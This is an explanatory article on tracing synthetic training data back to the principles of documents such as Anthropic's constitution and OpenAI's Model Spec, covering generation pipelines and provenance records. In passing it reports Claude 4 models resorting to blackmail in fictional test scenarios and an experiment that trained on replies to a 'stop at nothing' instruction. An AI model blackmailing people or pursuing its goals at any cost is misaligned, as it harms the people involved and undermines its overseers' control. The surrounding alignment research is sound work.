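# Tracing generated training examples back to the written principles that produced them

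## What does it mean to trace a training example to a written principle?

Developers of large language models now publish long documents that set out how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Given a passage from one of these documents, a language model can write thousands of conversations, stories or rankings that show the passage in use, and a later model can train on them. Tracing a training example means finding the passage used to generate it.

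Some of these documents divide into parts more easily than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, a larger set of defaults that they can, and short worked examples that usually pair a compliant reply with a violation. Readers can usually cite a rule by its heading, such as "Do not lie". Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a continuous explanation of values and the reasons for them, keeping bright-line rules for a few high-stakes cases. A "principle" can be any rule, value or section that one can cite separately, and with a text like Anthropic's, the people who build the data partly decide where one principle ends and the next begins. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an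 Anthropic pipeline that starts with this decision, breaking the constitution into smaller sections so that different prompts can address each one.

A generated example is an item of training data that a model wrote, and it can take several forms. In a conversation, a user asks something and an assistant replies as the developer would like, and the model in training learns to produce the assistant's side. A preference pair contains two replies to the same request and a label marking the better one. Midtraining documents look like ordinary articles or stories, and developers train on them after pretraining (the long first stage on general text) and before teaching the model to converse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies during training and a scoring system rewards some of them. The principle may then be in the scoring system's instructions, and the text it shapes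 does not exist until training is under way.

Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution to write documents, conversations, replies and rankings, which can all be used to train later Claude models. The principle behind an item can be very broad. For one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. An accurate tag for such a story may have to name the whole constitution.

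### Three kinds of link

Saying that a training example comes from a principle can mean three things. A *recorded link* exists when a stored record shows that the model had the principle in its context when it wrote the example. A *content link* exists when the example's text expresses or applies the principle. A *causal link* exists when the example would have been different if the principle had been absent or worded differently.

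An invented example shows how some of these links can hold without the others. Suppose a developer puts the principle "If the assistant does not know something, it should say so" into a model's prompt, stores the prompt, and asks for a short conversation. In the conversation the model writes, a user asks when the village church was built, and the assistant says it does not know and suggests asking the parish office. Without the principle, the model would have had the assistant invent a date. All three links hold in this case, because the stored prompt contains the principle, the assistant's reply follows it, and the reply would have been different without it.

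Suppose the prompt and the stored record stay the same, but the model writes a conversation in which the user asks to convert three miles to kilometres and the assistant answers "about 4.8". If the model would have written the same conversation with the principle deleted, the recorded link holds but the other two fail.

The content link can also exist on its own. A different model that was never given the principle but habitually admits ignorance could write the same church conversation word for word. The text would apply the principle, even though nothing in it depended on the principle.

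An example can have the causal link alone. Suppose the developer gives the model the principle but doesn't keep the prompts. The model would have written the church question, but because of the principle it avoids anything the assistant might not know and writes the miles question instead. That conversation exists only because of the principle, but there is no record of this and no one could tell from reading it.

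Researchers who study provenance, the record of what went into producing a thing, have long recognized the gap between a recorded link and a causal one. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for describing provenance, illustrates it with an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the picture, but one would not normally say that the picture was derived from that paint. Derivation therefore requires some influence as well as use and production, though the standard does not attempt to define when that influence exists. Similarly, if a model received a principle and ignored it, one would not normally say that the training example it generated was derived from that principle.

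The definition of a causal link above also needs refining, for two reasons. First, models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt will usually differ. The comparison has to hold the random choices fixed or compare many samples written with the principle against many written without it. Second, "absent" is ambiguous. If the writing model was trained on the constitution, deleting a principle from its prompt may change nothing, because the model already behaves that way. The principle then has no effect through the prompt but may have a large one through the model's earlier training. This could be common, since Claude writes training data for later Claude models.

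Content links have their own weakness, because a text can fit several principles equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a small demonstration using fine-tuning conversations in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit both a principle of favouring affordable things and a principle of favouring American things. The researchers trained two copies of one base model, each on documents about a different one of these principles, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The model trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper items in areas like art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A judge who read only the cheese conversations could not have told which principle they served, even though the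 principle affected what each model learned from them.

### From specification to behaviour

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, place the relation between source and example at the head of a longer chain:

*z* → *x* → *m* → *r* → *b*

Here *z* is the source specification, the material from which a model generates data, and *x* is the generated item. The manifest *m* is a fixed, versioned list of the items used in training, *r* is the training run that used it, and *b* is a behaviour of the trained model. In the invented example, *z* is the sentence about admitting ignorance, *x* is the church conversation, and *b* might be how readily the trained model says "I don't know" when asked about an obscure date.

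Chang and Zhu's specifications were scenarios, written by hand, for synthetic Japanese recordings of handovers between care workers. A principle can also serve as a specification, but a prompt may contain several principles or a whole constitution, so *z* is often a set. Chang and Zhu recommend keeping such many-to-many relations rather than forcing each item into a single source.

The central argument concerns the first arrow and compares two histories. In history A, source *z* generates item *x*. In history B, a different source *z′* generates the same *x*, and somebody later labels it *z* without recording what the label means. In both histories, the item enters the same manifest *m*, the same run *r* uses it, and the trained model shows the same behaviour *b*. If someone asks which training items generated from *z* could lie behind *b*, the right answer includes *x* in history A but not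 in history B. But the stored values of *x*, *m*, *r* and *b* are identical, so any method that works from them must return the same answer for both histories and be wrong for one. A better method or more computing power can't fix this, because the input doesn't record which source generated *x*.

The remedy is to record whether *x* was "generated from" *z* or "matched to" *z*. This distinction matters for principle tags, the fields that name the principle behind an example. A tag containing only "principle: honesty" might mean that the prompt contained the honesty principle, which is a recorded link. It might also mean that a judge, a model that scores examples, read the finished text and thought honesty fit best, which is an estimate of a content link.

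As logic the argument is short and hard to fault, though it rules out less than it may seem to. It shows that nobody can restore a missing relation with certainty. Good guesses remain possible, because two unlike principles will seldom produce the same conversation word for word. If *P*(*x* | *z*) is the chance that a model given *z* writes *x*, then the odds between two candidate sources are

*P*(*z* | *x*) / *P*(*z′* | *x*) = [*P*(*x* | *z*) / *P*(*x* | *z′*)] × [*P*(*z*) / *P*(*z′*)]

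An analyst can be nearly sure which principle produced a text when the text is far more likely under one principle than the other. In Chang and Zhu's case, the text is equally likely under both, so it doesn't change the analyst's initial odds. Constitutions probably produce many cases close to this one because their principles overlap. For example, a reply that gently corrects a user's mistake could come from a passage on honesty, on respect for the user, or on avoiding flattery.

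The prompt used to generate a training example would show which principle produced it, but the prompt is usually not kept with the example. Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt when they sampled replies, then removed them before training so that the model would learn the behaviour without needing the instructions. Unless a pipeline stores those instructions elsewhere, the link between principle and example is routinely lost. Chang and Zhu audited their own project and found that keeping this link takes some care even in a small project.

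### How tracing differs from behaviour attribution

The last part of the chain, from training examples to model behaviour, belongs to a separate field called behaviour attribution, which studies which examples made a trained model act as it does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) frames this as a prediction that the model would no longer show the behaviour if it had trained without those examples. Researchers call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support what a model said, whether or not the model learned from them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) treats the two together because people who need a reliable answer often want both.

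Tracing and contributive attribution are easy to confuse because both involve a counterfactual. To test whether a principle shaped an example, researchers remove the principle from the writing model's prompt and generate the example again several times. To test whether an example shaped a model, they remove the example from the training data and retrain the model. Retraining is prohibitively expensive for large models, so researchers mostly rely on estimates. The result of one test doesn't establish the result of the other. A principle may have strongly shaped a conversation that had no measurable effect on the model, and a conversation with a large effect may not have been shaped by the principle in its tag.

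In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) study models for tabular data, which train on artificial tasks generated by a program that logs how it built each one. For every task, they have the logged provenance and a separate estimate of the task's influence. For selected groups of tasks, they also measure the effect of removing the group and retraining. They explicitly treat the log as a description of what produced a task, never as evidence of how the task affected the model, and their removal experiments support this caution.

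A known source also doesn't make an example good. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, had a model generate financial text, kept half of it, retrained the model on that half, and repeated the cycle three times. One rule selected passages by how weakly a detector tied them to a known source model, and another by a separate model's score. The rules picked substantially different passages, but Armstrong detected no stable difference in how fast the resulting models got worse. With five runs per rule, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Its sources were also models, not principles, so it supports the point only by analogy.

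Chang and Zhu claim only that provenance is necessary for attributing behaviour to a source. A complete chain shows the candidate paths from *z* to *b*, but other methods are needed to test whether *z* influenced *b* through any of them.

### Why developers would want to do it

The most routine reason to trace examples is that principles change. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially since 2024, usually writes it to run up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text. One section used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that needed calculation, but newer models learn to do so without the advice. A developer who had generated examples from a rule like that would want to find and replace only those examples when the rule changed. If the developer had recorded which rule each example came from, they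 could look the examples up. Otherwise they would have to regenerate everything or search for text that seems to fit the old rule. Replacing the examples is worthwhile only if the rule has a causal effect on what the writing model produces, since a model that ignored the old wording may well ignore the new.

Tracing also helps find the source of a fault, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality, defined by a written prompt, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". They found that the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to replies without the personality, and investigators found many more examples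 in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data after that model's training had begun.

The investigators were lucky that their fault involved a rare word, which works as a tag. Excessive deference and needless warnings have no such marker, so a list of every example generated under a suspect instruction would be much more useful for tracing them. Missing training data can also cause a fault. When Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, they considered whether some part of training had encouraged it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data. Nearly all the relevant data showed ordinary chat, while the tests had the model use tools. Tagging examples by principle and setting, then counting the tags, would reveal some of these gaps before training.

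Controlled experiments depend on the same sorting. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows two clauses of an invented charter that its fine-tuning never demonstrated. This required knowing which clauses each fine-tuning example demonstrated. A record of which clause an example was generated for is not enough, because the example may also happen to illustrate a clause that the model is supposed not to have seen.

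For people outside the company, the most important reason to trace examples to principles is auditing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and aims for all other training to be consistent with it. A reader can compare the published text with how Claude behaves, but cannot tell from either one whether the training data followed the text. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, a 2026 legal analysis, argues that disclosures about where synthetic data came from should include the assumptions built into its production, because the data's usefulness and the ways it can go wrong depend on them. The same reasoning applies to data generated from a constitution, where the passage in the prompt is one of those assumptions. An auditor who receives a file of principle tags would still have to ask when the developer attached them,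 because tags added later to examples from another source would look identical.

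## How do developers turn written principles into training examples?

In most published methods, a person or a model writes a request to an assistant, and a model then writes the response with some part of the constitution in its prompt. Often a further pass improves the response. The developer then deletes the constitution text and trains on what remains. For tracing, it matters how much of the constitution was in the model's prompt, at which step, and what the developer deleted afterwards.

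### Adding a principle to an existing request

The earliest methods started with prompts unrelated to any particular principle and applied the principles to the responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. Its constitution had 16 short rules about harmlessness, each consisting of a request to criticise a reply and a request to rewrite it. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a rule drawn at random.

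In one illustration, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The model then criticises its answer as an invasion of privacy that may be illegal, and writes a revision that advises against the idea. The training example contains only the user's question and the revision, without the first answer, the critique or the written rule behind the critique.

Bai and colleagues drew a rule at random for each revision and trained on revisions from all four rounds, so many of these examples have no single source. A fourth revision descends from four draws. If each of the 16 rules is equally likely, the chance that all four draws differ is 15/16 × 14/16 × 13/16, or about two in three. A developer who logged the draws could list every rule involved, but could not tell from the list which one mattered. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful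 content, so the most recent rule may often have changed the least. The researchers wanted variety more than coverage of each rule. They found that adding rules made the revisions more diverse but did not raise harmlessness scores, and many of the 16 rules had similar meanings.

The same project also produced preference pairs. The model trained on the revisions wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one rule, which the researchers again drew at random. The rule affected only the label, because the model that wrote the responses never had the rule in its prompt. A tag naming the rule would therefore describe the judgement and not the text. The judging model's prompt also contained other rules, because the researchers included sample comparisons with their own randomly drawn rules.

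*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SELF-ALIGN, a method in which the model chooses which written rules apply to each request. The researchers put 16 numbered rules and five demonstrations in the prompt of a base model, one that had only been pretrained. In the demonstrations, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" before it answers. For example, when a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that it should follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). The model imitated this pattern on new requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on only the requests and answers, without the rules, demonstrations or thoughts, to produce an assistant called Dromedary.

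Those deleted thoughts were in effect principle tags that the writing model attached as it worked, and they would have been easy to keep. They would have been weak evidence, though, because the rules a model names may differ from the ones it relies on. The recorded link connects each example to all 16 rules, because all 16 were in every prompt. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this approach only works while every rule fits in the prompt. Their short list and its demonstrations already took up more than 1,700 tokens.

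With a longer policy, the developer has to select the parts that apply to each request. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training request came with a safety category. OpenAI put the safety specifications for that category in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and had a model reason about the request and answer it. Another model with access to the policies filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the system prompt and trained on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

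Unlike Sun and colleagues, OpenAI kept the reasoning so that the trained model would learn the content of the policies from it. This also helps with tracing, because the text of an example can still refer to the policy that the writing model received. The recorded link depends on the category label. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) presents the method as a mapping from categories to policies, so anyone with the label and the right version of the mapping can look up the policy text. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open dataset made in a similar way. A model sorted requests into eight safety categories, which produced 41,000 triplets of request, category and policy before any reasoning was generated. If the sorting model put a request in the wrong category, the triplet would still correctly show which policy the writing model received, but that policy would be the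 wrong one for the request.

### Starting from the principle

When a developer attaches principles to existing requests, coverage depends on the requests, and a principle that none of them happens to test will produce few useful examples. Newer pipelines start with the principle and generate situations that test it. They fan out from each principle to several types of request, and from each type to one or more concrete situations.

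Kutasov and colleagues built their "difficult advice" data this way. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for help. The fullest account of the process has seven steps:

1. Claude receives the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worries the researchers, which is a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. It lists principles that have a basis in the constitution and seem relevant to the problem.
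2. For each principle, Claude proposes several types of prompt.
3. For each combination of principle and type, it invents a scenario that would test a model's belief in the principle.
4. It turns the scenario into a system prompt and a user message.
5. A model answers this draft. Claude reads the scenario, the draft and the answer, and rewrites the draft to make it more realistic, for example by removing users who introduce themselves by name.
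6. A model answers the improved prompt with a relevant part of the constitution added to its system prompt.
7. A new instance of Claude, with the relevant section in its prompt, rewrites the response to fit the constitution more closely. This rewrite turned out to matter more than any other step the researchers tested.

In one published transcript, which the researchers picked at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid says attackers are exploiting the delay while automated defences wait for human approval. The architect asks whether to raise the threshold above which approval is needed. The assistant declines to name a number, suggests a tiered system, and recommends that operations staff and executives make the decision together. A reader can tell that the conversation concerns human oversight, but it doesn't mention the constitution, and a principle about caution could equally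 have produced it.

The amount of text Claude works from also changes during the process, from the whole constitution in step 1 to a single principle in steps 2 and 3 and a section in steps 6 and 7. The principle is in Claude's own words and may condense several passages. Kutasov and colleagues describe the text added in step 6 as the part about being safe, which suggests that conversations with different starting principles may have shared it. If so, logs of steps 3 and 6 would list different sources for the same conversation, and both would be correct. A shorter account of the same pipeline starts by dividing the constitution into sections, which would tie each conversation to text that Anthropic wrote.

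Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted this recipe to train small add-on modules for open models, and they removed much of the ambiguity. Their pipeline uses Claude's constitution in two forms. One is the full text, about 34,000 tokens long, and the other is an index of its 39 sections. Claude extracts each principle from an individual section, and the pipeline uses the index to find that section again when a model writes the response and when a fresh instance rewrites it. From 40 principles, 10 types per principle and 10 situations per type, they get

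40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 scenarios.

Every one of these has a single source section from the beginning, and each principle stands behind 100 of them.

The 40 principles don't cover the 39 sections evenly. Lowet and Kurzeja reused the worry about extreme, self-interested action as a one-sentence "behavioural seed", which steered the extraction towards material on oversight, honesty and self-interest. The seed appears only in the first prompt, but it affects every conversation because it helps determine which principles the conversations are generated from. A log that began with the scenario would not include the seed.

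Some features of the generated text come from the pipeline rather than from any principle. In the constitutional corpus, a third of the system prompts originally began with "Deployment context:" because of a phrase in the prompt template. To separate such effects from those of the constitution, Lowet and Kurzeja ran nearly the same pipeline on a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. Comparing the two corpora gives an idea of what the constitution contributed to the dataset as a whole. It can't establish the causal link for a single example, because the handbook leads to different scenarios, on topics such as gardening and travel.

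Training examples are easiest to tag when the pipeline keeps one small principle with each example throughout. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes such a pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash. The team split a bulleted list of desirable traits into chunks, for example one per trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a scenario for a chunk, turned it into a user prompt, and answered with the trait in its system prompt. It refined the answer against the same chunk in a separate conversation. The instructions told the model to embody the trait without referring to the document, so the trait may be hard to identify from the text alone, though it is easy to record when the example is generated.

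Google DeepMind suspects that generating midtraining documents from a short list of traits forces those traits into places where they don't belong, and can teach a model to display a trait even when the situation doesn't call for it. The source document that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to follow them. The team did not test this suspicion in isolation, but if it is right, developers will have reason to prefer examples that draw on several principles at once, which are harder to tag.

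In reinforcement learning, a principle can also stay attached to a training example as grading criteria. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an OpenAI dataset in which a model generates each conversation from descriptions of one trait and one domain. The 15 traits and 12 domains allow 180 combinations. In an example for truthfulness in health, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study that the assistant cited earlier is real. One of the grading criteria for that conversation is that the response should clearly retract the claim. These criteria determine the model's reward during training. Jagadeesh and colleagues derived the traits from recurring concerns in alignment research rather than from OpenAI's Model Spec.

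### Writing from the whole document

Fan-out can start from types of document instead of principles, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues generated midtraining documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then drafted documents of each subtype with the whole constitution in its prompt. A new instance, given the same constitution, reviewed and rewrote each draft, and a final step scored the documents for consistency with it.

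No step in the pipeline assigns these documents a source section. The rewriting instructions describe each document as focusing on one small part of the constitution, but Claude chooses that part while writing. A tag can therefore name only the whole constitution, unless the pipeline prompts Claude to record its choice. A text search could later match documents that quote the constitution to sections, but it wouldn't work for a science fiction story, which under the drafting instructions should not refer to the constitution. Claude could also write several documents in one go to make them differ from each other, in which case a document depends partly on the ones before it.

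Lowet and Kurzeja's corpus contains both sorts of example. Besides the advice conversations, they had Claude write fictional stories about a well-behaved AI, using the full text of the constitution for drafting, rewriting and scoring. The stories make up about 40 million of the finished corpus's 45 million tokens, so only about a ninth of the corpus by length can be traced to a section, even though it has a careful section index.

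A pipeline can also assign a section and still supply everything else. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) did this with invented five-rule constitutions, following steps from Li and colleagues' midtraining work. Claude Opus 4.6 divides the constitution into domains and then subdomains, copying the passages that belong to each subdomain word for word. It extracts assertions about the assistant's character from those passages, with instructions not to invent any. It then proposes types of document that could convey the assertions, comes up with ideas for each type, and writes the documents. Baines and colleagues similarly planned most of their documents around single charter clauses and the rest around "holistic" themes.

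Each of Khursheed and colleagues' documents comes with a subdomain, the matching passages and a list of assertions. But the prompts for the last two steps also contain the full constitution, so the model may draw on any of it. An accurate tag would have to distinguish the passage the model was supposed to write about from the other text available to it. The finished document sometimes helps identify that passage. For example, one document explains the assistant's taste in cheese by citing Rule 3 of its constitution.

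Khursheed and colleagues did not assign rules to their question-and-answer examples. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions with all the rules in its prompt. Gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, answered them with the whole constitution in its developer message, which works like a system prompt, and with an instruction to refer explicitly to the relevant parts in its reasoning. A judge then labelled the source of the reasoning as the constitution, an outside policy, both or neither. The researchers dropped answers whose reasoning relied on an outside policy, because gpt-oss-20b has built-in rules that could also lead it to an acceptable answer. Few pipelines come this close to checking for a causal link between the constitution and the answer, but the check is indirect because it depends on the model's stated reasons being its real ones. The researchers also kept answers labelled "neither".

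Some training examples pair a request written for one principle with a response generated from all of them. For *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They wrote several requests by hand for each statement and had a model generate more. A separate "teacher" model then answered every request with the whole constitution in its system prompt. It also answered requests from an existing general-purpose dataset, which weren't tied to any statement.

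Maiya and colleagues then collected 12,000 transcripts in which the model trained on this data reflected on its character or talked with a copy of itself. In one, a model trained to be relaxed writes a biography of itself that lists "eight guiding principles", including always staying chill. The transcripts were meant to teach details of character that go beyond the original constitution, and any that succeed can't be traced back to a written principle.

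### Deleting the principle before training

Context distillation means training a model on responses without the instructions that shaped them. The finished example may still contain a system prompt, which a reader can mistake for those missing instructions. In the power grid conversation, the system prompt is part of the fictional scenario and tells the assistant to help organisations defend themselves while maintaining "appropriate human oversight of critical decisions". It may have contributed to the assistant's answer, but the section of the constitution that the pipeline used for the response does not appear. Lowet and Kurzeja also left the scenario's system prompt in their conversations, though they excluded it from the text that the model learns to produce.

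The prompt left in the training data can even contradict the one that shaped the response. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues generated responses to scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave, adding short instructions about honesty, transparency or deference to humans rather than passages from the constitution. In one variant, they inserted a different instruction, to "stop at nothing" to achieve the model's goals, and then trained on the well-behaved responses. This worked better, apparently because the model learned to behave well despite the instruction.

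Preference pairs can preserve some information about what the deleted text did. Google DeepMind tried a version of its pipeline in which the model wrote a preferred response to each prompt with the trait in its system prompt and a rejected response without it. This is close to the comparison that defines a causal link, but a critique step ensured that the rejected response did not fit the trait closely, so the pairs probably exaggerate the trait's effect. In Maiya and colleagues' pairs, the teacher wrote the preferred response with the constitution and the smaller model in training wrote the rejected one without it, so the difference between the responses may be due to the constitution or to the change of model.

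The table compares the pipelines. A source "from the start" is one that the pipeline assigns before any model writes the request or document.

| Pipeline | Unit of principle | Where it enters | What developers delete or keep | One source from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, revisions | One random rule per revision | Critique and rewrite | Delete rules, critiques and first answer | No; up to four rules per response |
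| Bai and colleagues, preference pairs | One random rule per comparison | Choice of the better response | Delete the rule, keep the label | No; one rule for the label only |
| Sun and colleagues | All 16 rules | Response | Delete rules, demonstrations and reasoning | No; the model chooses |
| OpenAI, deliberative alignment | Policy for a safety category | Response | Delete the system prompt, keep the reasoning | No; a category, assigned to the request |
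| Kutasov and colleagues, difficult advice | A principle, then a section | Scenario, response and final rewrite | Leave the section out of the conversation | Yes, a principle in Claude's words |
| Kutasov and colleagues, documents | Whole constitution | Draft and rewrite | Drop the prompt; quotations may remain | No |
| Lowet and Kurzeja, advice | One of 39 sections | Principle, response and final rewrite | Leave the section out, keep the scenario's system prompt | Yes, a section |
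| Lowet and Kurzeja, stories | Whole constitution | Draft, rewrite and scoring | Drop the prompt; stories never mention the source | No |
| Google DeepMind, conversations | One chunk, such as a trait | Scenario, response and refinement | Delete the system prompt | Yes, a chunk |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | One trait, with one domain | Conversation and grading criteria | Keep the criteria for grading | Yes, a trait |
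| Khursheed and colleagues, documents | Assigned passages plus the whole constitution | Every step from planning to draft | Drop the prompt; rule numbers may remain | Yes, but the model has the rest too |
| Khursheed and colleagues, questions | Whole constitution | Question and response | Delete the developer message | No |
| Maiya and colleagues, preference pairs | One statement for many requests, all of them for responses | Request and preferred response | Delete the system prompt | For some requests, not for responses |

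## What has to be recorded, and in which versions?

Most of the developers above delete the principle before training, so they can trace an example back to it only if they store the link elsewhere. A principle tag alone doesn't show which edition of the document the principle came from, which model wrote the text, or whether a later step replaced most of that text. To know this, a developer also has to save generation metadata, a record of how each step produced its output, while the pipeline is running.

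### A complete record for one example

A developer might make the invented conversation about the village church in four stages. First, a model receives the principle "If the assistant does not know something, it should say so" and the topic "village history", and writes a user's question about the age of the church. The model then answers the question with the principle in its system prompt. It replies that it doesn't know, but adds that most English village churches are medieval. A newer version of the model rewrites the reply, replacing the remark about medieval churches with a suggestion to ask the parish office. Finally, a judge scores the conversation against the principle and a filter keeps it for training.

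The full record might look like this, with every name and number made up:

| Field | Question | Reply | Rewrite | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Q-118 | R-118 | W-118 | W-118 |
| Principle and document version | P-07, version 1 | P-07, version 1 | P-07, version 1 | P-07, version 1 |
| Seed | "village history" | – | – | – |
| Prompt template | question, v3 | reply, v5 | rewrite, v2 | judge, v4 |
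| Model snapshot | writer, 10 Feb 2026 | writer, 10 Feb 2026 | writer, 1 Apr 2026 | judge, 15 Mar 2026 |
| Sampling settings | temperature 1, random seed 411 | temperature 0.7, random seed 412 | temperature 0.7, random seed 413 | temperature 1, five samples |
| Code version | 8c1e | 8c1e | a407 | a407 |
| Parent item | none | Q-118 | R-118 | – |
| Content hash | 5d0a… | e27b… | 91cf… | 91cf… |
| Judge scores | – | – | – | 6, 6, 5, 7, 6 |
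| Filter outcome | – | – | – | kept; median 6, pass mark 6 |
| Manifest | – | – | – | May 2026 training set, version 2 |

The principle and document version show which rule the model received and how it was worded. Both are recorded at every stage because a pipeline that runs for several weeks may draft replies under one version of the document and rewrite them under the next.

The seed is the starting material that makes this conversation different from others about the same principle, and it explains why the example is about a church. (The number that starts a random number generator is also called a seed, but it belongs with the sampling settings.) The prompt template is the fixed wording around the principle, and its version shows what other instructions the model received. A developer who discovers that a template left a quirk in the text, as Lowet and Kurzeja's did, can use the version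 to find every item that might have it.

The record for each example needs the dated snapshot of the model that generated it, because providers change models without renaming them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to change the style and quality of its responses. An example labelled only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could come from before or after that update. In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, so examples generated with o4-mini that week may have come from the withdrawn version.

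Sampling settings, mainly temperature, show how much chance went into the wording. Higher temperatures make the model pick less probable words more often. Recording the code version captures effects that the other fields miss, such as a bug that cuts off long replies.

The parent item is the earlier text that this one came from. By following parents backwards, a developer can see that the parish office appeared only in the rewrite, and that an earlier reply mentioned medieval churches. The content hash is a short string computed from the text. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, so a developer can use it to check that a text is the one the record describes. Identical texts have the same hash, so each item also needs its own name.

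Judge scores and the filter outcome show why the example was kept. The individual scores should be kept too, because a developer may later change the pass mark. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests in which a model grades each reply five times, from 1 to 7, for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. A reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. The grader's instructions include the Spec, so a new edition also changes the grader. For this reason, the judging column above has a document version too.

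The manifest answers whether the example was in the training set. Without it, the record shows only that the example was eligible.

A record like this can be small, because most fields can point to something the developer stores once. If 4,000 conversations each had a 34,000-token constitution in the prompt, saving every prompt in full would mean storing 136 million tokens of the same text. The developer can instead store one copy of each edition, with a hash, but must then make sure that nobody edits that copy.

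### What an audit of a small pipeline found

Few developers have published a check of their own records. Chang and Zhu did so for the synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers. Their pipeline turned handwritten scenarios into structured notes and checklists of facts, turned those into spoken dialogue, and rendered the dialogue as audio in several voices. For some copies they planted omissions or false statements in the notes on purpose. The audit went through the records in five passes:

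1. Check that every item has an identifier and the required fields.
2. Join each item's source, text, notes, facts and audio.
3. Sort every quality signal by what produced it and what effect it had.
4. Check the manifests for wrong counts, for scenarios shared between training and test data, and for how versions relate.
5. List the available generation metadata and the terms of access and licensing.

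The 113 recordings that the company had selected for quality review, about an hour and a half of audio, all had unique identifiers, transcripts, notes and checklists, though one note had an empty field.

Quality signals needed more care, because a single "quality" column would have mixed several different kinds. A planted error removed a recording from the training data, but an automatic alert, raised when speech recognition disagreed with the script, did not. Human reviewers had judged how realistic some recordings sounded, and had separately reviewed 12 of the notes for correction and changed eight. In a constitution pipeline, an "honesty score" column could cause the same confusion if it held a judge's rating for some examples and a human reviewer's for others.

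The manifests were also consistent. The first listed 221 recordings, and a later one listed 313, including all of the first 221. Neither manifest had a scenario in both its training and test portions. Two training runs used the same 182 recordings from the first manifest, and each run's stored outputs covered exactly the other 39, which Chang and Zhu had held back for testing. They could therefore connect the manifest to the training runs, and the runs to the resulting behaviour.

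They could not trace exactly in the other direction, from a recording back to what produced it. The records identified the generating models by floating aliases, which a provider can point at a different model, instead of by dated snapshots. Individual recordings carried no record of the speech software or code that made them. One of the prompts used for checking had no version number. A file that merged several sources hid some of the scenarios, and the later batch lacked a record of its speech-recognition check. Each affected recording could therefore have been produced in several ways that were consistent with what the company had stored.

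All of these gaps concern how the recordings were made, the part of the chain that matters for tracing principles. They were also easy to avoid, because a pipeline can write the code or prompt version beside each item as it runs. Someone who adds the version a year later will partly have to guess.

Chang and Zhu turn these findings into a minimal list of what to keep:

- hashes of the content and of the item
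- the source seed and the policy for selecting it
- versions of the generator, prompt, code and rendering software, and the temperature
- the item's status before and after filtering
- membership of a manifest that nobody can alter
- the identity of the training run
- the identity of the stored behaviour, such as a particular output

They also name six relations that a record should distinguish: generated-from, selected-into, trained-on, detected-by, reviewed-as and matched-to. Without these labels, examples with different histories can have identical records. In the church example, the question is generated from P-07 and the finished conversation is selected into the May manifest. If someone later decides that the conversation also illustrates a principle about politeness, that link should be recorded as matched-to.

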